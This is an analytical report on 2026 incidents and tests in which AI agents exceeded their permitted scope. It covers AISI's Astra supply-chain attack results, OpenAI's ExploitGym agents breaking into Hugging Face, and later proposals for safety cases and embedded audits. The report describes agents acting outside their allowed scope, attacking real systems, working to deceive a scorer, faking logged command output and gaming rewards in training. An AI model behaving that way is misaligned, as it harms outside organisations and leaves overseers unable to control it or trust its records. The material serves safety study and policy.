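The test with the forbidden target followed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the company Hugging Face. Testers gave the models nearly impossible hacking exercises and placed an easier target in an off-limits part of the test system. Astra never attacked that target, and solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported 0% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of this kind.

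On 28 September, AISI published a very different result from tests it had run before the model's release. The tests were simulated, so no real systems were at risk, and the filters that normally block cyberattacks were off. They included supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software they depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack against targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

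OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra was much better than its predecessor at staying within its limits, while AISI's simulations suggested that it was much worse. Both can be right, because the tests differed. OpenAI's test contained two planted targets inside the test system, while AISI's agents could reach a simulated internet with software developers to deceive. An agent can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target without learning to avoid the other. Astra may also have recognised one test more easily than the other, or behaved worse in AISI's because it detected the simulation, which AISI named as the main limitation of its results.

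As in the shutdown experiments, clearer instructions helped but did not fully prevent violations. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission limits an agent only if a person answers and the agent waits for the answer.

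AISI thought Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in another of its evaluations had already acted against real people and organisations. The simulations measured what the model tends to do without the safeguards that OpenAI designed to block this behaviour in the released product. If those safeguards work, users of that product face a lower risk.

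In its system card, revised on 9 September, OpenAI warns against reading too much into the zeros, because a model could pass all of these tests and still ignore a restriction in another setting. A broader test supports this warning. When OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it sometimes still used privileged access without clear approval. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, said the model recognised so many tests that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

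Experiments like these can disprove a claim that an agent reliably obeys, but they cannot prove it. Using only one kind of simulation, AISI found frequent violations that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. No number of clean results could have ruled these violations out, because there is always another kind of situation to try. AISI described the search for failures not seen in any earlier model as an "urgent and open technical question". The results also do not carry over to the next model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that by December 2026 AISI was already testing the hacking abilities of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

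## Incidents in which agents acted on real systems without permission

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Laboratory experiments had left open whether agents would treat real organisations as they treat fictional ones. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew that it came from another company's safety test.

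Three documents describe most of what happened. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading records of what the agents did.

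### The task the agents had

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. According to METR, the agents were clearly told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure. They were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block hacking so that it could measure everything the models could do.

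Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%). An agent with an impossible task could give up or look for another way. The model behind most of the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, rarely gave up because OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to this model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

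### From a message board to a break-in

OpenAI's agents installed software from a shared package store inside the company's network. On 8 July some of them noticed traces of other agents in the store and began leaving messages there. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Within hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

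They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held off submitting it because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents divided up the work of fooling this scorer, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt but gather information for the others. Most of the agents' effort went into this deception, but OpenAI had never set up such a scorer. METR found that the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

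Their search for information about the scorer led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working credentials of Hugging Face users on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in total.

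By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters, copied private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused accounts or systems belonging to customers of two other companies. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets.

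### How the companies found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real threats from routine alerts, detected it from several signals taken together. The company shut the agents out on 13 July. A large fraction of them had already stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not determine.

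When Hugging Face announced the breach three days later, it could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or who was responsible. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead used an open model on their own computers and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

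On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own role three days later. Responders investigating a separate alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to how much OpenAI had noticed before the breach. The technical report describes four occasions when OpenAI noticed warning signs.

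| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access | In early July the leaders of incident response still did not know how much the board mattered |
| 27 June | An alert showed agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
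| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken over the package store as administrators | OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the known gaps and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face |

The agents had been on the internet without permission for about 11 days before OpenAI acted. Once staff understood what was happening, they stopped the evaluation, and they later shut down every copy of the research model. OpenAI had failed to limit the agents but could still stop them, so the incident was not a loss of control if that term means a state that is hard or impossible to reverse.

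Repairing the damage was harder than stopping the agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its machines, but it could not make private data that had left its systems secret again.

### What METR concluded about motive

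METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and considers the two motives hard to separate.

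OpenAI described the attack more simply, as an attempt to cheat by finding the answers. The difference matters for control because stealing answers spoils a test result, while an agent that studies how people check its work may learn to defeat the check. METR found that the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, but it saw only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people.

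In the transcripts that METR read, agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged the same limit and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts contradict an earlier report in Fortune (2026), from late July, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may well be right.

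Few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account because it considered this social engineering. METR searched all the transcripts and found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human to what was going on, but none that had tried.

METR also found that agents had faked the recorded output of commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All of the fakes it found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but METR could not exclude subtler cases. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the faked entries in the transcripts it gave to METR.

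METR's findings have other weaknesses. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the text. The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. METR also acknowledged that, while editing, it had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, although it stands by its conclusions. The basic facts are better supported than the explanation of motive, because two companies with separate records identified the same credentials and staging account.

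### Bengio's three conditions

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, about the breach, on 21 September. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio said that three conditions had now come together in a real system: an agent had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let it do so. Researchers had previously warned that these conditions together can lead to people losing control of an agent.

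A misaligned goal is one that conflicts with what the user intends. In extracts from the brief published in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the Panel explains why it separates such goals from ordinary errors. An AI that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge usually improves as its abilities do. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may become more dangerous as its abilities improve, because it gets better at planning for that goal. The Panel considers cheating on the evaluation and hiding the evidence a goal that the developers "had not assigned".

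OpenAI had not assigned this behaviour, but its training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent whose task was to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, although the website had no such function. It took over the computer to change the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI's review of the training found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one of the runs behind the research model, attempts to probe systems outside the task had also become more common.

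Capability is the best documented of the three conditions. After OpenAI closed the gaps that agents had exploited in June, other agents found a previously unknown flaw in the package store within days. The environment also made the incidents possible, because tens of thousands of agents were running at once and all used the same package store, where they could notice one another and find a path to the internet.

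If any one of these three conditions had been missing, the breach would probably not have happened. They are therefore a useful checklist for prevention, but they do not give the probability of a disaster, and the Panel did not claim one. The Panel said in its press release that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, and that this uncertainty is not evidence that agents will remain controllable.

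The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Under this definition, people can lose control of a system even if its off switch still works, if they cannot rely on noticing in time that they need to use it. The July breach comes much closer to meeting this definition than one that requires control to be hard or impossible to regain.

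### What an incident can prove

A single incident, like a failed test, refutes a claim that something cannot happen. Before July, a developer might have argued that agents without direct internet access could not attack an outside company, or that agents would ignore messages from strangers urging them to break their rules. The breach disproved both claims. It also answers the objection to the blackmail experiments that nobody had seen agents do comparable harm outside a constructed story.

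Calculating how often such incidents happen also requires counting the runs in which nothing went wrong. METR reported that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands, but OpenAI withheld the exact number as commercially sensitive. The share of agents that took part would be about 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 and less than 1% if it launched 80,000.

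Even the exact number would not support a forecast, because formulas such as the rule of three assume independent trials and these agents recruited one another. Fewer than a quarter of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them showed that the attack worked, and hundreds more joined within hours. In estimating how often such breaches occur, the 700 agents are therefore closer to one event than to 700. A repeat of the same test might produce no attackers if no agent found the credentials, or thousands if one found them earlier.

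Comparisons within the incident are more informative. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. Even without knowing the overall rate, developers can remove impossible tasks and limit how long an agent may keep trying.

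UK AISI reported how often its agents took unsanctioned actions, a count that is missing from the Hugging Face case. In 122 runs with access to the live internet, it found 19 such actions across 10 runs, or about 8% of runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate for tests of this kind would lie between roughly 4% and 15%. This rate can't be applied to an office assistant that books travel, but it does show that unsanctioned actions were not a fluke in these tests.

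Other companies have had breaches too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, names Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentions an investigation by the state of Alabama.

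That entry also shows why nobody should calculate rates from such databases. Its AI-written summary combines the three companies' cases and reads as if all of them involved attacks on Hugging Face, but METR found only OpenAI's models in that attack. Counting entries would record several incidents as one, and counting companies would wrongly attribute the breach to the other two.

Incident databases contain only what someone has noticed, understood and chosen to publish. Hugging Face noticed the July attack but did not know whose agents had carried it out. If OpenAI's responders had not found the matching credentials, the public record would probably attribute the attack to a criminal using an AI system, and the case would count as misuse. After learning that its agents were responsible, OpenAI said so publicly, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. If an agent breaks into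 a company with weaker monitoring, the incident may never be recorded. A low number of reported incidents is therefore poor evidence that incidents are rare, and a rising number may partly reflect better detection.

Good investigations can make up for some of this. METR proposed, as The Decoder reported, that investigators establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. METR's own inquiry at OpenAI covered none of these questions because the two organisations had agreed to leave them out.

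### Whose failure it was

Some critics think the word "misalignment" puts the blame in the wrong place. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a fault in a model. They say this turns corporate misconduct into a technical mystery that calls for more computer science, while established rules on corporate liability are overlooked. They also object to the Panel's choice of this case for its first brief and to its lack of transparency. Eryk Salvaggio had earlier argued that the Panel's July report hides human responsibility.

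Security specialists reached a similar diagnosis. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws familiar lessons: isolating whatever runs code, giving each account as little access as possible, and replacing credentials often. The attacker used known techniques, though its speed and autonomy were new.

There is a good deal of evidence for these critics' view. People wrote the impossible tasks, connected the agents to one package store, switched off the filters and decided on 27 June to let the run continue. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But on 8 May an agent with an unsolvable spreadsheet task had already tried to break into the package store. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and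 by 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet. Several researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that the setup affected the models' behavior. OpenAI tested how readily its models would attack outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, this tendency fell by a factor of more than 100, without retraining, when the models ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. The remaining risk depends on the original attack rate. If half of all runs had ended in an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in 200.

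The agents' conduct is harder to explain by a configuration error alone. Their instructions specified which flaw to use, and they wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but nearly all of them went ahead. A few agents with the same environment and access refused or limited what they did. The open path to the internet would have been harmless if the agents had reliably stayed within their task. Fixing a setup one gap at a time can also achieve little. In early July, OpenAI closed the known holes, and the agents found another almost at once.

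People can be responsible for an incident even if the model was misaligned. Developers choose what training rewards, so an agent that has learned to cheat is a result of their decisions as much as a badly isolated server is. Tucker and colleagues are therefore wrong to treat a faulty model and a faulty company as alternatives. They are right about the Panel's emphasis, since it described the training of agents as the graver concern, but it also called the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident.

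Their argument about liability does not depend on that choice. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A company can be negligent without malice. A court could leave open whether an AI model can have goals and still ask whether OpenAI should have stopped the run in June.

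Control depends on the responsible people and their equipment as well as on the model, so blaming an incident on the configuration does not show that control was intact. A guarantee must also account for the chance that staff misread an alert. If an alarm detects 99% of escapes but the people on call act on only half the alerts, they will stop only about half of the escapes.

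## Safety cases and independent audits

In June 2026 an alarm at OpenAI worked, but the staff who responded to it advised that the run did not need to stop. No test of the model would have revealed this weakness in the human response. Engineers in dangerous industries try to address such weaknesses with a safety case, which must cover the whole system, including the equipment and the people who run it.

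### How engineers build the argument

A safety case starts from a top claim. For a railway line, the claim might be that the chance of a collision in any year of service stays below a stated figure. The engineers split this into sub-claims, for example that the signals keep trains out of occupied track and that drivers obey the signals. They keep splitting until each sub-claim rests on evidence, such as a test, a calculation or a maintenance record. A nuclear operator uses the same form to argue that a reactor will shut down and stay cool after any of a list of faults, and an aircraft maker uses it to argue that no single failure will bring the aircraft down.

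Many engineers draw a safety case's argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) traces the notation to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of informal argument. Engineers using the notation must state why a set of sub-claims together supports the claim above it. Many arguments are weakest at this step, because even many good test results can fail to fully support the claim.

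The reasons in a safety case are also defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them. Engineers call a doubt raised this way a defeater. Suppose the signals detect trains using an electric current through the rails, and wet leaves interrupt it. The signal tests in the file are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim that trains stay apart. A careful author looks for defeaters and either answers them or admits that they remain.

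Accidents helped to spread the use of safety cases. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led the British offshore industry to adopt them. Porter and colleagues name growing complexity as another cause, especially in car electronics. In defence, aviation and healthcare, safety cases often inform the decision to approve a system before anyone uses it. McDermid noted in his article for the University of York that the person who must accept the argument is often a regulator, who needs enough knowledge and skill to judge it.

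### Incapable, contained or trustworthy

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues worked out how to apply the method to advanced AI. A developer can argue that a system is incapable of causing the harm in question, that outside measures would contain it if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try. A fourth argument, meant for a more distant future, relies on people deferring to the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

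An argument from incapability is the easiest to test, since a model that fails every simple hacking exercise is unlikely to break into a bank's network, but it stops holding as models improve. An argument from containment can hold for a capable model, but the people containing it have to find every way out before the model does. An argument from trust would still work for a model that nobody could contain, but it has the weakest evidence, because it relies on how the model behaves when it may be able to detect that it is being observed.

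*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to release, where "safe enough" means that the risk is not unacceptable. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for its own future models and wrote that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is "probably infeasible". It still wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A safety case with such a limit would be a guarantee in Aguirre's sense, but Anthropic's sketches did not establish one. The company expected a full version to need far more detailed measurements and possibly hundreds of pages.

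### A safety case for an office agent

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email and shared files to carry out 50,000 tasks a year. The company's main worry is that the agent will pass a confidential file to an outsider, which nobody can undo. The top claim of the safety case is that the chance of this happening within a year is at most 1%.

The company cannot argue that the agent is incapable of leaking confidential files, because a leak requires only the ability to read files and write messages. It instead relies on both a filter that blocks confidential files in outgoing mail and some evidence that the agent can be trusted.

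| Sub-claim | What it rests on | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to send a confidential file out in at most one task in 1,000 | A test: 3,000 simulated tasks without an attempt | The agent recognised the simulation |
| The filter misses at most one attempt in 10,000 | A test: 30,000 trial messages without a miss | The agent rewords the file so that the filter does not recognise it |
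| Email is the agent's only route to outsiders | An assumption, from a list of the agent's permissions | The list leaves something out |
| Staff suspend the agent after a blocked attempt | A few drills, and an assumption that staff act the same way on a busy day | Staff dismiss the alert |

Applied to the two tests, the rule of three gives upper bounds of 50 attempts a year and one miss by the filter per 10,000 attempts. The expected number of leaks in a year is then at most 0.005, so the chance of any leak is at most about 0.5%. The top claim therefore holds by a wide margin, even if the staff never suspend the agent. McDermid gave a reason to leave the staff out of the calculation, which is that people may be unable to keep concentrating and unwilling to override technology they have learnt to trust.

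Suppose the company shares a project folder with a client, and whoever wrote the permissions list forgot about it. The agent sometimes saves a confidential file there, perhaps only because the folder has the project's name on it. If one attempt in ten uses this folder, the evidence allows five leaks a year instead of 0.005, and the chance of at least one rises to about 99%. These files don't pass through the filter, so it raises no alert and the staff have no reason to suspend anything.

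All 33,000 test results are still correct. They covered the filter and the agent's behaviour in simulated tasks, but the error was in the line of the table that nobody had tested. OpenAI made the same kind of mistake when it overlooked the shared package store in its hacking test.

More testing would help with some of these doubts. The company could plant a dummy confidential file and ask a hostile tester to get it out by any route, which might well reveal the folder that outsiders can open. It could also remove the agent's access to all such folders, which would make the assumption much easier to check. Neither step does much to support the claim about how often the agent tries if the agent behaves differently in simulations.

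### OpenAI's conditions for continuing a training run

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying this method during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

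The documentation would cover training, containment and monitoring. Developers would check their training tasks and scoring programs for flaws that reward cheating, and would measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they would block a run if this awareness crossed a set threshold. They would also hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders, since a model whose reasoning affects its reward could learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it. For containment, they would have partly trained models attack the test environment to find its gaps, and would keep unalterable records of what agents did.

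The monitoring rules respond to the summer's failures. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. This guards against unread alerts, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when the on-call staff read the alert and explained it away.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of who would judge the documentation. Someone from another team looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to answer. The documentation then goes to senior leaders, including the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can read the documentation, and auditors are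 to have enough access to check it. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI would start a plan to pause every run that depends on that argument.

Everyone with a veto under this plan works for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, proposes giving vetoes to the board and technical staff too, so that one level of management does not hold them all. He also wants OpenAI to treat attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He considers the plan far ahead of current practice but does not think carrying out every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries that OpenAI will list known dangers one by one, the same approach that led the office agent's owner to miss the folder.

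The September guidelines left out the use of models after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases, and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to employee use and another to move from there to public use. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product, so its safety argument depends more on trust when the model can reach more people and systems. On oversight, OpenAI wrote only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

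By the start of December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had proposed an industry-wide rule that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They left open who would enforce the rule and what part governments would play.

### What "very low" risk means

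Anthropic sums up its safety arguments with verbal risk ratings in the system cards it publishes with its models. In 2026 it rated the risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Opus 5.5.

A verdict that a model's risk is "low" is a summary judgement by people who have seen the evidence. It differs from a guarantee because it has no number attached. One reader may take "low" to mean a chance of one in 100 over a year, and another may take it to mean one in 100,000. The verdict is also hard to disprove. If a model rated "low" causes a serious incident, the developer can reply that low risks sometimes come true. By contrast, someone who had claimed at most one failure in 10,000 tasks would have to give up the claim after 20 failures in 10,000 tasks.

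If Anthropic used the words in the same way both times, the difference between the two verdicts is more informative than either word alone. It suggests that Anthropic judged its newer model to be riskier, or was less sure that it was safe. Publishing this is a point in favour of the company's candour. A customer who accepted the risk of Opus 5 should not assume that the same decision covers its successor. It is impossible to tell how much the risk rose. Many customers could ignore a tenfold increase from one in a million, but most would worry about a tenfold increase from one in 1,000.

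### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, argued that they invite confirmation bias. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted them to try to show that the system is unsafe, as engineers do in a hazard analysis, where they start from an accident and work out every way it could happen.

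The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod illustrates her argument. In September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. They had left many of the hazards they listed unresolved. The defence company QinetiQ, which was supposed to act as an independent adviser, had supported the work without checking it properly.

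AI developers have a much shorter record to be complacent about, but they have more to gain from a favourable answer. A company that judges its own training run pays for any delay, while outsiders bear part of the risk. The dissent report in OpenAI's plan is a sensible response to Leveson because it makes finding faults somebody's job, but whether it works depends on how safe that person feels reporting them. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had violated policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (statement reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety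 researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, but employees who believe the researchers may write milder dissents.

Defenders of safety cases can point out that most of these faults lie in how people wrote and reviewed the documents. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and understandable to the people who operate the system. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep their writers focused on the danger. Porter and colleagues warn against working through a template mechanically, but argue that writing an argument out in full lets other people examine and improve it. For example, an outsider who read the line "email is the agent's only route to outsiders" in the office agent's safety case would know at once what to check, whereas a list of test scores would not have pointed to the folder. Feakins, Habli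 and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also want to keep the method, but to rethink its foundations for frontier AI using what older industries have learnt.

I find no reply, however, that makes a safety case stronger than its evidence.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside auditor has less reason than a developer to want a favourable answer. Lawmakers have turned to audits in Illinois, through SB 315, and in California, through a registry of AI auditors. A developer cannot drop a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient, as it could a voluntary agreement. A registry can help the public find out who is auditing AI systems. But neither provides a test that would show whether people can keep control of an agent, and an auditor who sees only what the developer chooses to provide will mostly repeat the developer's view.

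In September 2026, after Anthropic had committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Outsiders have usually tested the finished model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. A model can do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs, and testing the model will not reveal those.

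On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the American government. The terms below come mostly from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
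|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; restricted contact with employees |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
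| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Under these terms, evaluators can see much less than an employee can. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the four groups had access to the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

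Apollo's task shows how a safety case depends on the evaluator's access to records. Apollo set out to examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that hard tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it when used inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Together these would support an argument that a model can be trusted, or at least that OpenAI would catch any subversion. Each claim needs different records, so an evaluator who could see only the training data might settle whether training rewarded subversion but would not know what the model did once employees began to use it.

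Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the audit's scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted it as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

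The public knows about the dispute partly because Apollo insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that. Readers who know what an evaluator could not see can discount its conclusions accordingly, but they still don't have the missing evidence.

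### What an auditor can certify today

An auditor with good access can certify that a developer followed a process. For a training run under OpenAI's plan, the auditor could confirm that someone from another team wrote a dissent report, that the training team answered it, that each senior reviewer had the chance to use a veto, and that staff acknowledged every priority alert in time. These are facts about the past, and tamper-proof records would be enough to verify most of them. An auditor can also certify narrow technical claims, such as that a power switch worked in 30,000 trials under stated conditions.

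No auditor can yet certify that people will keep control of a capable agent in open-ended use. Certification would require an accepted upper bound on how often the agent tries to escape its restrictions, and confidence that every possible escape route has been listed. The tests that could supply the bound lose much of their value if the agent recognises them. An auditor can also search for an unlisted route and fail to find one, as OpenAI's staff did in early July.

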